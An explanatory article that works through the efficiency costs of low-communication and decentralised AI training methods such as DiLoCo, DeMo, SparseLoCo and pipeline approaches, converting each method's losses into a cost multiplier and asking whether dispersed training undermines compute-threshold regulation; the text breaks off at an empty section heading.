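# The extra cost of low-communication AI training, and which actors can afford it

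## What is low-communication training, and why does its cost matter for oversight?

Low-communication training spreads the training of one AI model across chips in several places that exchange data over slow links. The best-known methods are DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, and DisTrO, from the startup Nous Research. Developers have traditionally packed thousands of chips into one data centre and connected them with very fast cables. The newer methods reduce the need for those cables, usually at some loss of efficiency. The size of that loss matters to governments as well as engineers, because many proposals for overseeing powerful AI assume that anyone who trains a large model needs a large, visible cluster of chips.

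### How a training run works

A language model is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of numbers (the weights, or parameters) and a recipe for using them to predict what text comes next. Training adjusts the weights to improve those predictions. In each training step, the chips process a batch of text, predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) and measure the errors. From these they compute a gradient, which gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would improve the predictions. They then shift all the weights a little in that direction. A large run may repeat this step a few hundred thousand times.

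Researchers summarize the result of training as a loss, the model's average prediction error on text it wasn't trained on. Loss is a crude guide to what a model can do, but it lets researchers compare the costs of training methods that bring the same kind of model to the same loss.

Training a model takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations, called FLOP, and the total measures the run's compute. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 10 billion parameters that learns from a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. INTELLECT-1, which the startup Prime Intellect trained over the public internet, had that many parameters and training tokens, according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), an overview from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI. The largest decentralised runs at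 that time used about a thousandth of the compute used to train the leading models.

A single chip would need many thousands of years to train one of those leading models, so developers divide the work. The simplest method is data-parallel training, in which each group of chips holds a replica, a full copy of the model, and processes its own share of the batch. The replicas compute different gradients because they process different text. Before the next step, they exchange and average these gradients, then all make the same change to their weights. This keeps the copies identical and gives the same result as one enormous machine processing the whole batch.

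This is simple, but it puts a heavy load on the network. A gradient contains one number for every weight, so each message is as large as the model itself. The chips exchange gradients at every step, and they sit idle during any part of the exchange that engineers cannot overlap with useful work.

### Why the chips need a fast network

Epoch AI considers the extreme case of training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, by plain data parallelism over home connections that upload at 60 megabits per second. Each gradient holds 671 billion 32-bit numbers and has to be uploaded and then downloaded, so one exchange moves about 43 trillion bits and takes about eight days. The real training run processed 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 steps. With one exchange per step, training would take roughly 5,000 years, and the chips would be idle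 for nearly all of that time.

For 235,000 exchanges to fit into two months, each would have to finish in about 22 seconds. The link would have to carry about two trillion bits per second, some 30,000 times the speed of the home connection. Distance also slows each exchange. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, a news article on dispersed training, the researcher Ege Erdil explains that every connection along a route adds a fixed delay, and that light in optical fibre travels at only two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum.

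Developers put their chips in one place to save money and time, not because the mathematics of training requires it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) notes in a footnote that AI clusters are typically concentrated in large data centres because communication over distance is inefficient.

Low-communication methods mostly reduce how often replicas exchange updates. Each replica trains alone for many steps before the replicas combine what they have learned. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, put the saving in communication at up to a factor of 500. In the DeepSeek example, that would cut 5,000 years to about ten. That is still far too long, but a somewhat better connection and some compression of the messages could close the rest of the gap.

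The replicas drift apart while they train separately. Their combined progress no longer matches what a single large machine would have achieved, and Epoch AI notes that the finished model can be worse as a result.

### Distributed and decentralised runs

A colocated run trains a model on one cluster with a fast internal network. A dispersed run trains one model at several sites, over slower links. Policy writers often confuse two kinds of dispersed run. Kryś and colleagues propose calling training "distributed" when one entity coordinates it across distant sites, and "decentralised" when a community contributes the compute without a central coordinator. Their examples are xAI's Grok 3 for training in one place, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for distributed training, and INTELLECT-1, whose chips were on different continents, for decentralised training.

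Training runs so far have not fully met the definition of "decentralised". Kryś and colleagues concede that no training protocol had become fully decentralised by mid-2025, and INTELLECT-1 had a company behind it. Chip ownership more reliably separates distributed from decentralised training. A distributed run uses a few large sites that belong to one owner, while a decentralised run uses many sites that belong to many owners.

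The owners also have different reasons for using several sites. Large companies have the chips and the money, but they struggle to get enough electricity in one place, and several sites can draw on several local power supplies. According to Kryś and colleagues, the biggest runs of 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, about what 80,000 households use, and the forecasts they cite reach 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Large companies can also pay for good links between their sites. Transformer quotes Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft alone had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres.

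Decentralised projects are short of chips and hope to pool hardware that other people own. Many of their backers also want models that no single company controls. Their contributors mostly have ordinary internet connections, so the projects depend on low-communication methods far more than Microsoft or Google does.

### Why oversight leans on large clusters

Compute governance is the idea that governments can steer AI through the hardware it needs. Sastry and colleagues make the case for it by comparing compute with AI's other technical ingredients, data and algorithms. Once someone has published a dataset or an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects, so compute is what the paper calls excludable, quantifiable and detectable: owners can refuse access to chips, inspectors can count them, and the large numbers needed for a leading model are hard to overlook.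 Very few firms make the most advanced chips, which makes them easier to restrict, count and detect.

Dispersal most directly threatens detectability, which depends on the size of data centres. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes far larger new facilities, which have the power capacity of small countries and cost tens of billions of dollars. Epoch AI's researchers follow their construction through satellite images and public permits. The largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so outsiders usually have many months to notice one, even without the builder's cooperation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite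 images as an independent check on what companies publish, and as one tool for verifying future international agreements.

Legislators have also written compute thresholds into law. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The model is then classed as having "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. *Article 51* requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary.

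California's threshold is ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The department must review this definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. New York's law takes effect on the same day. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same threshold and counts operations the same way. The governor signed this amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both states single out "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, and New York reserves its heaviest duties for them.

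Under these definitions, a dispersed run counts just as a colocated run does, including any extra operations it needs, because none of them refers to a building, a cluster or a network. Suppose dispersal raised the FLOP required for a given loss by half. A model that would have taken 8 × 10^24 FLOP on one cluster, under the European threshold, would then take 1.2 × 10^25 and cross it.

The location of training matters when someone has to check what developers are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the rules in the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on figures that developers report themselves. None of the three has an independent technical means of confirming those figures, or of establishing that developers have disclosed every relevant run. A 2023 US executive order asked cloud companies to report large clusters, which it defined by computing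 speed (more than 10^20 operations per second) and by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Its definition depended partly on a fast network, which low-communication methods make less necessary.

Distributed training runs may not weaken this arrangement much. The compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that the fears are overstated, because only around a dozen companies own data centres that could supply a frontier run, even one spread across several locations. A government can track those companies' chip purchases, and the firms that rent out chips know who their biggest customers are.

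That reply hardly helps in the decentralised case, in which thousands of owners might each contribute a few chips. Kryś and colleagues also worry that a fully decentralised run would have no operator whom a regulator could order to stop.

### From feasibility to cost

Few people still dispute that dispersed training can work. Companies have trained leading models across several data centres, and startups have trained much smaller ones over the internet. Ansari concludes that the assumption of centralised, identifiable data centres is "increasingly fragile". But Epoch AI argues that governments can regulate frontier training relatively easily as long as it makes economic sense only in the data centres of a handful of big companies. On that view, the price of dispersed training is what matters, because a method may work well and still be too expensive for the people who have a reason to use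 it.

Kryś and colleagues stress that low-communication training changes how developers can use compute without reducing how much of it they need, so any penalty adds to the already large cost of a colocated run. If the penalty is a few per cent, almost anyone who can assemble the chips for a colocated run can afford a dispersed one. If it is several-fold, an actor using dispersed training could not afford many of the models it could have trained on one cluster.

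The cost multiplier measures this penalty. It is the number of chip-hours a dispersed run uses divided by the number a colocated run uses to produce an equally good model, where a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. A multiplier of 1 means dispersal adds no chip-hours, and a multiplier of 2 means it requires twice as many chips, or the same chips for twice as long. The extra hours can come from additional training to make up for the replicas' drift, from waiting on the network, or from chips whose work never reaches the model because a machine dropped out. The models must be equally good because a dispersed run could otherwise match a colocated run's chip-hours but produce a worse model, and the multiplier would miss that penalty.

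The same multiplier also matters more to some actors than to others. A company that cannot get 5 gigawatts at one site may be glad to accept a multiplier of 1.2 if the alternative is waiting years for a power line. A startup that rents its chips pays cash for every extra hour. Volunteers with idle hardware may hardly notice the added expense, but there may not be enough of them.

Estimating the efficiency loss from low-communication training requires experiments that train the same model with and without it, and records of actual runs, because other evidence doesn't show how large the loss is. Transformer infers that the loss must be substantial from the continuing push for giant data centres, despite the difficulty of powering them. The direction seems right, but a giant site may have other attractions, such as needing only one construction project and one staff, so the inference can't supply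 a figure. Kryś and colleagues report that decentralised models score below others of similar size, but they are unsure how much this shows, because the developers mainly wanted to demonstrate that such runs were feasible.

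## How do the methods reduce communication, and what does each give up?

Engineers can reduce the network load of plain data parallelism by exchanging data less often, sending less each time, continuing to train while data is in transit, or splitting the model so that no site has to hold all of it. Recent systems combine several of these methods.

The main drawback of these methods is a higher learning penalty (p), the factor by which a run's FLOP must increase to reach the same loss, or lower utilisation (U), the share of time that chips spend computing. A change that improves one often worsens the other.

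### Exchanging less often: DiLoCo

DiLoCo goes back to federated averaging, an older technique in which separate devices each train a copy of a model and now and then average the results. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted it to language models. Training starts with M replicas that hold identical weights, θ, and have separate shares of the data. Each round then has five steps:

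1. Every replica trains alone for H steps, the synchronisation interval. It uses AdamW, the standard optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights) for language models. Replica m finishes with its own weights, θₘ.
2. Each replica subtracts its new weights from the shared ones it started with. The result is its pseudo-gradient: Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
3. The replicas exchange their pseudo-gradients and average them: Δ = (1/M) Σ Δₘ.
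4. A second, "outer" optimiser applies the average to the shared weights: v ← βv + Δ, and then θ ← θ − α(Δ + βv).
5. Every replica copies the new θ and begins the next round.

In the fourth step, α sets the size of the change. The term v is momentum, which carries over changes from earlier rounds, and β sets how slowly their influence fades. Suppose one weight starts a round at 0.50 and two replicas finish with it at 0.47 and 0.49. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.03 and 0.01, which average 0.02, so simple averaging would set the weight to 0.48. Momentum makes the change larger if earlier rounds moved the weight the same way, and smaller if they moved it the opposite way. Removing momentum from DiLoCo training of a 512-million-parameter model raised the final loss considerably, from 2.76 to 2.87 (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026, *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*).

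The 2023 experiments were small. Douillard and colleagues took a model with 150 million parameters that had already trained for 24,000 steps in the ordinary way, and trained it for another 64,000 steps with eight replicas. The replicas exchanged data once every 500 steps (H = 500), or 128 times in total. The model reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for plain data parallelism, which used the same compute and data but communicated 500 times as often.

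On that evidence, DiLoCo gave up nothing by communicating less, but the comparison may favour it. The team tuned the outer optimiser but not the inner training settings, and the data-parallel baseline used a batch eight times the normal size, which often calls for different settings. Another baseline spent the same compute on eight times as many sequential steps at the normal batch size and reached 14.72. It took eight times as long, but the model improved more per FLOP than with either parallel method.

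Later comparisons mostly show a penalty with eight replicas. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, from Pluralis Research, a startup that develops decentralised training, reports a perplexity of 18.65 for DiLoCo and 17.53 for plain data parallelism, for a 1.5-billion-parameter model with H = 100.

The penalty arises because the replicas' weights drift apart between synchronizations, and longer intervals allow more drift. After a hundred steps alone, a replica is correcting the errors of weights that no other replica has. In the 2023 tests, synchronizing every 1,000 steps (H = 1,000) instead of every 50 cut communication to a twentieth but raised perplexity by 2.9%.

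DiLoCo divides total traffic by H, but each message still contains one number for every weight, and every replica stops training until the exchange finishes. Koneputugodage puts DiLoCo's utilisation at 53% over links of 200 megabits per second and 36% at 100, compared with about 1% for plain data parallelism at either speed. DiLoCo therefore still leaves chips idle for about half the time at the higher speed and nearly two-thirds at the lower.

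### Sending smaller messages: DeMo and SparseLoCo

DeMo still exchanges data at every step but sends less of it. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024) argue in *DeMo* that the data replicas exchange in ordinary training is highly redundant, so most of it doesn't need to be sent. Nous Research built its DisTrO family of optimisers on this work.

Each worker keeps its own momentum, a running total of its recent gradients, and adds the latest gradient at every step. It splits this total into blocks of 64 by 64 numbers and rewrites each block as a sum of wave patterns, much as JPEG does with a photograph. It then sends only the k strongest of each block's 4,096 patterns. Each pattern covers the whole block, so even a very short message slightly adjusts every weight in it. The worker subtracts part or most of what it sent from its running total. What remains can be sent at a later step, once it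 has grown large enough to rank among the k strongest. The workers average the patterns they receive, convert them back and update their weights.

Peng and colleagues tested DeMo by training models with 300 million and 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens with 64 chips. For the smaller model, each chip sent 7.5 megabytes per step using DeMo with k = 8, compared with 637 megabytes using AdamW with plain data parallelism. For the larger model, each chip sent 55 megabytes per step using DeMo with k = 16, compared with 2,417 using AdamW. The DeMo models scored as well as the AdamW models or better on three standard multiple-choice tests.

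However, that comparison used recommended learning rates for AdamW. When the team tuned AdamW thoroughly, in shorter runs of the smaller model, the model learned more with it than with DeMo in the same number of steps. Sarfi and colleagues, who developed a competing method, also found a clear gap in AdamW's favor. Their 512-million-parameter model finished with a loss of 2.69 under AdamW and 2.83 at best under DeMo.

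DeMo also reduces downloads much less than uploads. Different workers select different patterns, so their messages do not average into one short message, and each worker has to download all of them. With k = 32 and eight workers, uploads shrink 128-fold but downloads only 16-fold. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend DeMo for linking a few data centres, each of which would train internally in the ordinary way.

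SparseLoCo, the method of Sarfi and colleagues, exchanges data rarely and also sends little each time. Replicas train alone for H steps and compute pseudo-gradients, as in DiLoCo. Each replica also keeps a buffer, eₘ, of everything it has not yet sent. An exchange then goes as follows:

eₘ ← βeₘ + Δₘ (add the new pseudo-gradient to the fading leftovers)

sₘ = Q(top-k(eₘ)) (select the largest values and round them)

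eₘ ← eₘ − sₘ (keep whatever the message leaves out)

θ ← θ − α · (1/M) Σ sₘ (average the messages and update the weights)

The second line does the compression. "Top-k" selects the k largest values, positive or negative, in each block of 4,096, and Q rounds each one to 2 bits, which allows only four levels. The third line is "error feedback", which keeps a small change that was not selected in the buffer, where similar changes from later rounds can add to it until it is large enough to send.

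In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used SparseLoCo to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. They sent 64 values from each block of 4,096. Each value took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position, so a block needed 64 × 14 = 896 bits, most of them for positions. Sending the full block at 32 bits per value would take 131,072 bits, which is 146 times as much. They also communicated only once every 30 steps (H = 30), so the total saving over sending full 32-bit gradients at every step was nearly 4,400-fold.

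Earlier attempts to combine top-k selection with DiLoCo had performed poorly. Sarfi and colleagues suspect that DiLoCo's outer momentum repeatedly amplifies the few large values that are sent, until they dominate. SparseLoCo has no outer momentum, and its buffer of leftovers seems to serve the same purpose. In their 512-million-parameter tests with eight replicas and H = 15, SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.70 while sending about 3% of the values, compared with 2.76 for DiLoCo, which sent all of them, and 2.69 for colocated AdamW. Rounding to 2 bits did no measurable harm, but rounding to 1 bit raised the loss to 4.79.

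The savings from longer intervals and shorter messages do not simply multiply, because a replica changes more over a longer interval and needs a longer message to describe the changes. The best share of values to send was about 3% at H = 15 but roughly 25% at H = 100, and even then the loss was 2.82. Lidin and colleagues sent 1.6% at H = 30. If the small-model results carry over to 72 billion parameters, that choice gave up some learning in exchange for shorter messages.

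### Worked example: a model with 10 billion parameters

Suppose each replica of a 10-billion-parameter model takes 10 seconds per training step, so it completes 8,640 steps a day if it never waits. A full message is 10 billion 32-bit numbers, or 40 gigabytes. Under plain data parallelism and DiLoCo, each replica uploads one full message and downloads the average. Under SparseLoCo, with Lidin and colleagues' settings, each replica uploads 0.27 gigabytes and downloads a message from every other replica. The table assumes 20 replicas.

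| Method | Steps between exchanges (H) | Sent per exchange | Sent per day | Received per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain data parallelism | 1 | 40 GB | 346 TB | 346 TB |
| DiLoCo | 30 | 40 GB | 11.5 TB | 11.5 TB |
| DiLoCo | 500 | 40 GB | 0.69 TB | 0.69 TB |
| SparseLoCo | 30 | 0.27 GB | 0.08 TB | 1.5 TB |

Plain data parallelism would need a continuous 32 gigabits per second in each direction. SparseLoCo would need an average of only 7 megabits per second for uploads and about 140 for downloads, which many home connections can supply. Compared with DiLoCo at H = 500, it uploads about a ninth as much but downloads twice as much. Its downloads also grow with every replica that joins, and at about 147 replicas, each exchange would bring in as much data as one full, uncompressed message.

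DiLoCo has options that the table leaves out. Its replicas can round their values to 8 bits, which cuts the traffic to a quarter.

Communication also comes in bursts, which daily averages hide. Over a link of 1 gigabit per second, uploading 40 gigabytes and then downloading another 40 takes nearly 11 minutes. At H = 500, this follows 83 minutes of computing, so utilisation is 89%. At H = 30, it follows only 5 minutes, and utilisation falls to 32%. A developer who wants short intervals to limit drift has to either shrink the messages or keep the chips computing during the transfer.

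### Training on while the data travels

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) describes a method designed to keep the chips busy. It divides the model into fragments of a few layers and exchanges them at different times. With two fragments and H = 100, for example, the replicas exchange one at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. Total traffic stays the same, but the bursts are smaller. For a 24-layer model split into three-layer fragments, the largest burst is an eighth of DiLoCo's.

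The replicas also keep training during the exchange. A replica sends its fragment and takes a few more steps before it receives the average. Its own copy of the fragment has changed by then, so it blends the two, typically in equal parts. The average is slightly out of date, which could harm learning, but in tests on a model with 500 million parameters, delays of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. The team advises a delay of no more than five steps, because longer delays saved little further time.

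Finally, the replicas round each value they send to 4 bits, which encode a sign and a power of two. This rounding had no visible effect on learning, but setting most of the values to zero harmed it, even when the replicas kept the largest ones. That agrees with what Sarfi and colleagues saw when they added top-k selection to DiLoCo without replacing its momentum.

With all three changes, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 25 billion tokens exchanged 1.1 terabytes in total, compared with 441 terabytes under plain data parallelism. The final losses were almost identical, at 2.66 and 2.67. The paper estimates that the run would take 40 minutes on an infinitely fast network and 53 minutes over a 1-gigabit-per-second link, while plain data parallelism would take 109 hours over the same link. But these runs had only two replicas, which is the easiest case for any such method. The simulator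 used for the paper's utilisation figures also leaves out traffic inside each data centre.

DiLoCo uses more memory than data parallelism. Ordinary training stores each weight and two numbers that AdamW needs for it. DiLoCo also stores the weight's last shared value and its outer momentum, which raises the total from three numbers per weight to five. Streaming DiLoCo can keep most of the additional numbers in slower, cheaper memory and fetch them one fragment at a time. For a model with 100 billion parameters, that reduces the extra demand on the chips' own memory from 66% to about 2%.

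Koneputugodage describes another way to overlap training with communication. Replicas average an older copy of their full weights in the background, then apply their newest changes on top. In the version that never stops training, replicas do not share those newest changes directly, so their weights differ more. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, utilisation at 200 megabits per second rose from DiLoCo's 53% to 100%, but perplexity worsened from 18.65 to 19.42. Training on a trillion tokens would take about 16 weeks instead of 29 but yield a somewhat worse model, so neither utilisation nor perplexity alone shows which method is cheaper.

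Streaming DiLoCo still requires the replicas to keep pace with each other, so one slow or broken site delays all the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, removes that requirement. Each replica trains at its own speed and reports its progress to a central program called the syncer. When a fragment is due for an update, the syncer waits only until a minimum number of replicas have reported, plus a short grace period if the network has time to spare. It then merges the versions it has collected, applies the outer optimiser and sends the result back.

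The merge weights each replica by the number of tokens it has processed since the last update, multiplied by its tokens per step. A replica that completes half as many steps of the same size therefore gets half the weight, and one that completes the same number of steps with half as many tokens per step gets a quarter.

Decoupled DiLoCo can waste computation. If a replica misses a merge, the new version of the fragment overwrites its own, and it loses whatever it had learned in that fragment since the last update. In exchange, a failure at one site no longer stops the others, and in the team's simulations a much larger share of a failure-prone system kept doing useful training.

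This trade suits a company with several data centres better than it suits volunteers. Koneputugodage points out that the syncer is a central component. Participants in a decentralised run would have to agree on each of its decisions and distribute the results to everyone, which would add a lot of overhead.

### Splitting the model itself

All the methods so far require each replica to hold the whole model. At three 32-bit numbers per weight, a model with 10 billion parameters takes up 120 gigabytes, not counting the working memory needed for training. That excludes most people who own a single chip. Lidin and colleagues expected every participant in their 72-billion-parameter run to supply at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are data-centre hardware.

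Pipeline parallelism lowers this barrier by giving each device only a few layers. The first device processes some text and passes its activations, a list of numbers for each token, to the device that holds the next layers. After the last layer, gradients travel back along the same route. Traffic between the devices depends on the number of tokens and the width of the layers, not on the total number of weights.

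In a pipeline, wider layers need less communication relative to computing. A layer of width n represents each token as n numbers and multiplies them by an n × n table of weights. That takes about n² multiplications, but the layer passes on only n numbers, so doubling the width quadruples the computing and only doubles the traffic. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) calls this the square-cube law, because processing n tokens together takes on the order of n³ operations and sends n² numbers.

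Over links of 500 megabits per second, measured utilisation rose from 18% for a small model to 32% for layers of width 4,096 and 82% for layers of width 12,288, as in GPT-3. A delay of 100 milliseconds, typical between continents, cut the 82% figure to 60%.

Faster chips have the opposite effect, because they finish computing sooner and then wait for the network. When Ryabinin and colleagues tested compressed activations, cheap T4 chips reached 92% of the speed they would have had on a perfect network, while the much faster A100s reached 66%. Chips are much faster now, so the same links would probably hold them back more.

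An ordinary pipeline also stops when one device fails. SWARM avoids this by assigning several devices to each stage and choosing a route for each small batch as training runs. Faster devices receive more work, and if one disappears, the others in its stage take over its work. Every few minutes, devices move from stages with spare capacity to overloaded ones. In a simulation based on when real rented machines joined and left, this rebalancing kept throughput at 96% of the best possible level, compared with 83% without it. The devices within a stage must still average their gradients, so some of the ordinary data-parallel traffic remains.

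A pipeline must send activations across the network at every step, because the next stage can't start without them. It therefore can't save communication by sending data less often, as DiLoCo does, and has to compress the data instead. Compression is riskier for activations than for gradients. Error feedback can send a missing piece of a gradient later, but an error in the activations passes straight into the following layers. Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Subspace Networks* that such errors can grow exponentially with the number of layers. In their tests, training failed when they used top-k selection and other standard compression methods at a 100-fold reduction.

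Ramasinghe and colleagues' own method, which Pluralis calls Protocol Models, makes the activations compressible from the start. Locating a point in a room normally takes three coordinates, but two are enough if the point is known to lie on a particular sheet of paper. The method restricts some of the weights in each layer so that, after each device subtracts a part that every device can work out for itself, the activations always lie in a known 40-dimensional slice of a 4,096-dimensional space. The device then sends 40 numbers per token instead of 4,096, and the next device reconstructs the activations exactly. The subtracted part comes from each token's identity and position, and every device stores a fixed table for it so that the receiving device can add it back. The gradients sent back shrink in the same way.

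The restriction narrows what the model can learn. The researchers argue that this does little harm, because the same weights drift towards a small slice of the space even in ordinary training. They also let the slice shift slightly every 500 steps. The additional computing came to about 1% in a 2-billion-parameter model.

In their largest test, the team split a model with 8 billion parameters across 64 low-end chips in four regions, over links as slow as 60 megabits per second. It trained as fast as the same model on the same kind of chips in a single region, while a version without compression was 13 times slower. The single-region chips had links of only 16 to 27 gigabits per second, so this baseline falls well short of a modern training cluster. To check learning over a full training budget, the team trained a much smaller model, with 640 million parameters, on 12 billion tokens. Its perplexity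 was 12.53, against 12.61 for an unrestricted model. These experiments don't show whether the restriction stays harmless in models hundreds of times larger.

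## How is lost efficiency converted into a cost multiplier?

Researchers report the drawbacks of low-communication training in different units, such as a higher loss, a share of time that chips sit idle, or a number of machines that dropped out. The cost multiplier (K) turns them all into chip-hours:

K = p × r × (U colocated ÷ U dispersed)

To derive the formula, suppose a colocated run needs C operations and each chip performs F operations per hour of uninterrupted computing. If the chips compute for a share U of the time, the run takes C ÷ (F × U) chip-hours. A dispersed run needs p times as many operations. Because some machines drop out, it also runs r chips for each chip whose work goes into the model, a ratio called redundancy. Dividing the dispersed total by the colocated total cancels C and F and gives the formula, as long as both runs use the same kind of chip and the colocated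 run has no redundancy (r = 1).

Suppose a dispersed run needs 25% more operations, runs 11 chips for every 10 whose work counts, and keeps its chips computing 80% of the time, compared with 95% on a single cluster. Then K = 1.25 × 1.1 × (0.95 ÷ 0.80) = 1.63. Each loss alone would raise the chip-hours by no more than 25%, but together they raise them by nearly two-thirds.

Only p and r add arithmetic operations. Low utilisation makes a run longer without adding to the FLOP total used in laws such as the EU's AI Act.

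### What utilisation and bandwidth figures leave out

*Survey of Optimizers* (2026) recommends evaluating a speed-up claim by asking which resource the researchers counted (tokens, steps, FLOP or seconds), what target the model had to reach, and what they compared it with. Most headline figures for low-communication training fall short on at least one of these points when used to find K.

In *OpenDiLoCo*, Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024) trained a model across two continents and kept the chips computing 90–95% of the time. That utilisation adds 5–11% to the chip-hours compared with a cluster that never waits, but it doesn't determine p. K was at most about 1.1 if the replicas learned as much per operation as a single cluster would, but at least 2 if they needed 1.9 times the FLOP. According to Epoch AI, INTELLECT-1's contributors computed for about 38 minutes and then exchanged data for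 7, which gives a utilisation of 84% but again no value for p.

A figure for bandwidth saved is even less informative. Sending less data raises utilisation only while the network is slowing the chips down. When Koneputugodage lengthened DiLoCo's interval from 100 steps to 500, utilisation over a 200-megabit link rose from 53% to 85%. That would cut K by more than a third if p stayed the same, but longer intervals usually raise p.

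Speed claims often use a slow baseline. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that Decoupled DiLoCo trained a model more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation methods. Such a ratio is little help in estimating K. Over Koneputugodage's 200-megabit link, DiLoCo's utilisation was about 50 times that of plain data parallelism, but only about half that of an ideal cluster.

Both values of U have to use the same definition of utilisation. In this literature, the word can also mean the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that a run achieves. *MuLoCo* (Thérien, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured 43% in that sense for DiLoCo on four servers of Nvidia H100 chips. Putting a colocated figure of that kind into the formula alongside OpenDiLoCo's 90–95% would make dispersal appear to halve the cost of training.

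### From a loss gap to extra compute

The learning penalty is harder to find than utilisation because researchers rarely measure it directly. They usually train one model with each method on the same amount of text and report the gap in final loss. Converting that gap into FLOP also requires knowing how fast loss falls as compute grows.

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) provides both. The team, from Google Research, Google Search and Google DeepMind, trained models with 35 million to 10 billion parameters, using both plain data parallelism and DiLoCo with one, two, four or eight replicas. The DiLoCo replicas synchronised every 30 steps (H = 30). The team trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute.

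For models up to 2.4 billion parameters, the team searched for the best learning rate and batch size for each method separately, and for the best outer step size for DiLoCo. That removes the main weakness of the original 2023 comparison. Such a search would have taken too much compute at 4 and 10 billion parameters, so the team predicted good settings from the smaller models. It trained no eight-replica models at those two sizes.

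For plain data parallelism, Charles and colleagues fitted this curve, in which L is the loss and N the number of parameters:

L = 18.129 × N^−0.0953

Converting it into a rule about compute takes three steps:

1. At six operations per parameter per token and 20 tokens per parameter, compute is C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so doubling the model quadruples the compute.
2. Since N grows as the square root of C, the exponent halves, and loss falls in proportion to C^−0.0477.
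3. Turning this around gives the compute that separates two losses: p = (L dispersed ÷ L colocated)^(1/0.0477).

The exponent in the last step is about 21, so small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. Offsetting a 1% higher loss takes about 23% more FLOP (1.01^21 ≈ 1.23).

At 550 million parameters, for example, plain data parallelism reached a loss of 2.653 and DiLoCo with eight replicas reached 2.698. The ratio of these losses is 1.017, which gives p = 1.42, so a colocated run could have reached DiLoCo's loss with about 70% of the compute. Calculating K requires this comparison, which uses only the data-parallel curve and doesn't depend on how DiLoCo's loss would fall with more training.

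Applying the same calculation to the other losses that Charles and colleagues measured gives these values of p:

| Parameters | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | 1.10 | 1.35 | 1.89 |
| 180 million | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.62 |
| 335 million | 1.03 | 1.20 | 1.53 |
| 550 million | 1.03 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.03 | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| 2.4 billion | 0.97 | 1.06 | 1.25 |
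| 4 billion | 0.96 | 1.06 | not trained |
| 10 billion | 0.96 | 1.06 | not trained |

The penalty grows with the number of replicas and shrinks as models get larger. With two replicas, the penalty disappears and DiLoCo does slightly better than plain data parallelism at 2.4 billion parameters and above.

A separate experiment supports the middle of the table. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a 512-million-parameter model trained on different text, also with eight replicas and H = 30. DiLoCo's loss was 1.7% above that of plain data parallelism, the same gap that Charles and colleagues found at 550 million parameters.

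All these values belong to H = 30. Charles and colleagues also tried intervals from 1 to 300 steps. Synchronising at every step did worst, which is odd for a method whose drawback is supposed to be drift. From there on, loss rose with the interval, though less steeply for larger models. They also trained models with up to four replicas on 4 and 16 times as much text, as developers often do in practice, and the methods kept roughly the same distance from each other. (They simulated the bandwidth that much larger models would need too, but that concerns U and not p.)

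A value for p lets us compare methods that trade learning per operation against time spent waiting, such as ordinary DiLoCo and Koneputugodage's version that never stops training. Converting the perplexities to losses by taking logarithms, and using the exponent from Charles and colleagues, gives a p relative to plain data parallelism of about 2.1 for the non-stop version and 1.6 for DiLoCo. Compared with a cluster that never waits, K is also about 2.1 for the non-stop version, but idle time over 200-megabit links raises it to about 3.0 for DiLoCo. The non-stop version is therefore nearly a third cheaper on those links, even though it learns less per operation.

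### How far the conversion holds

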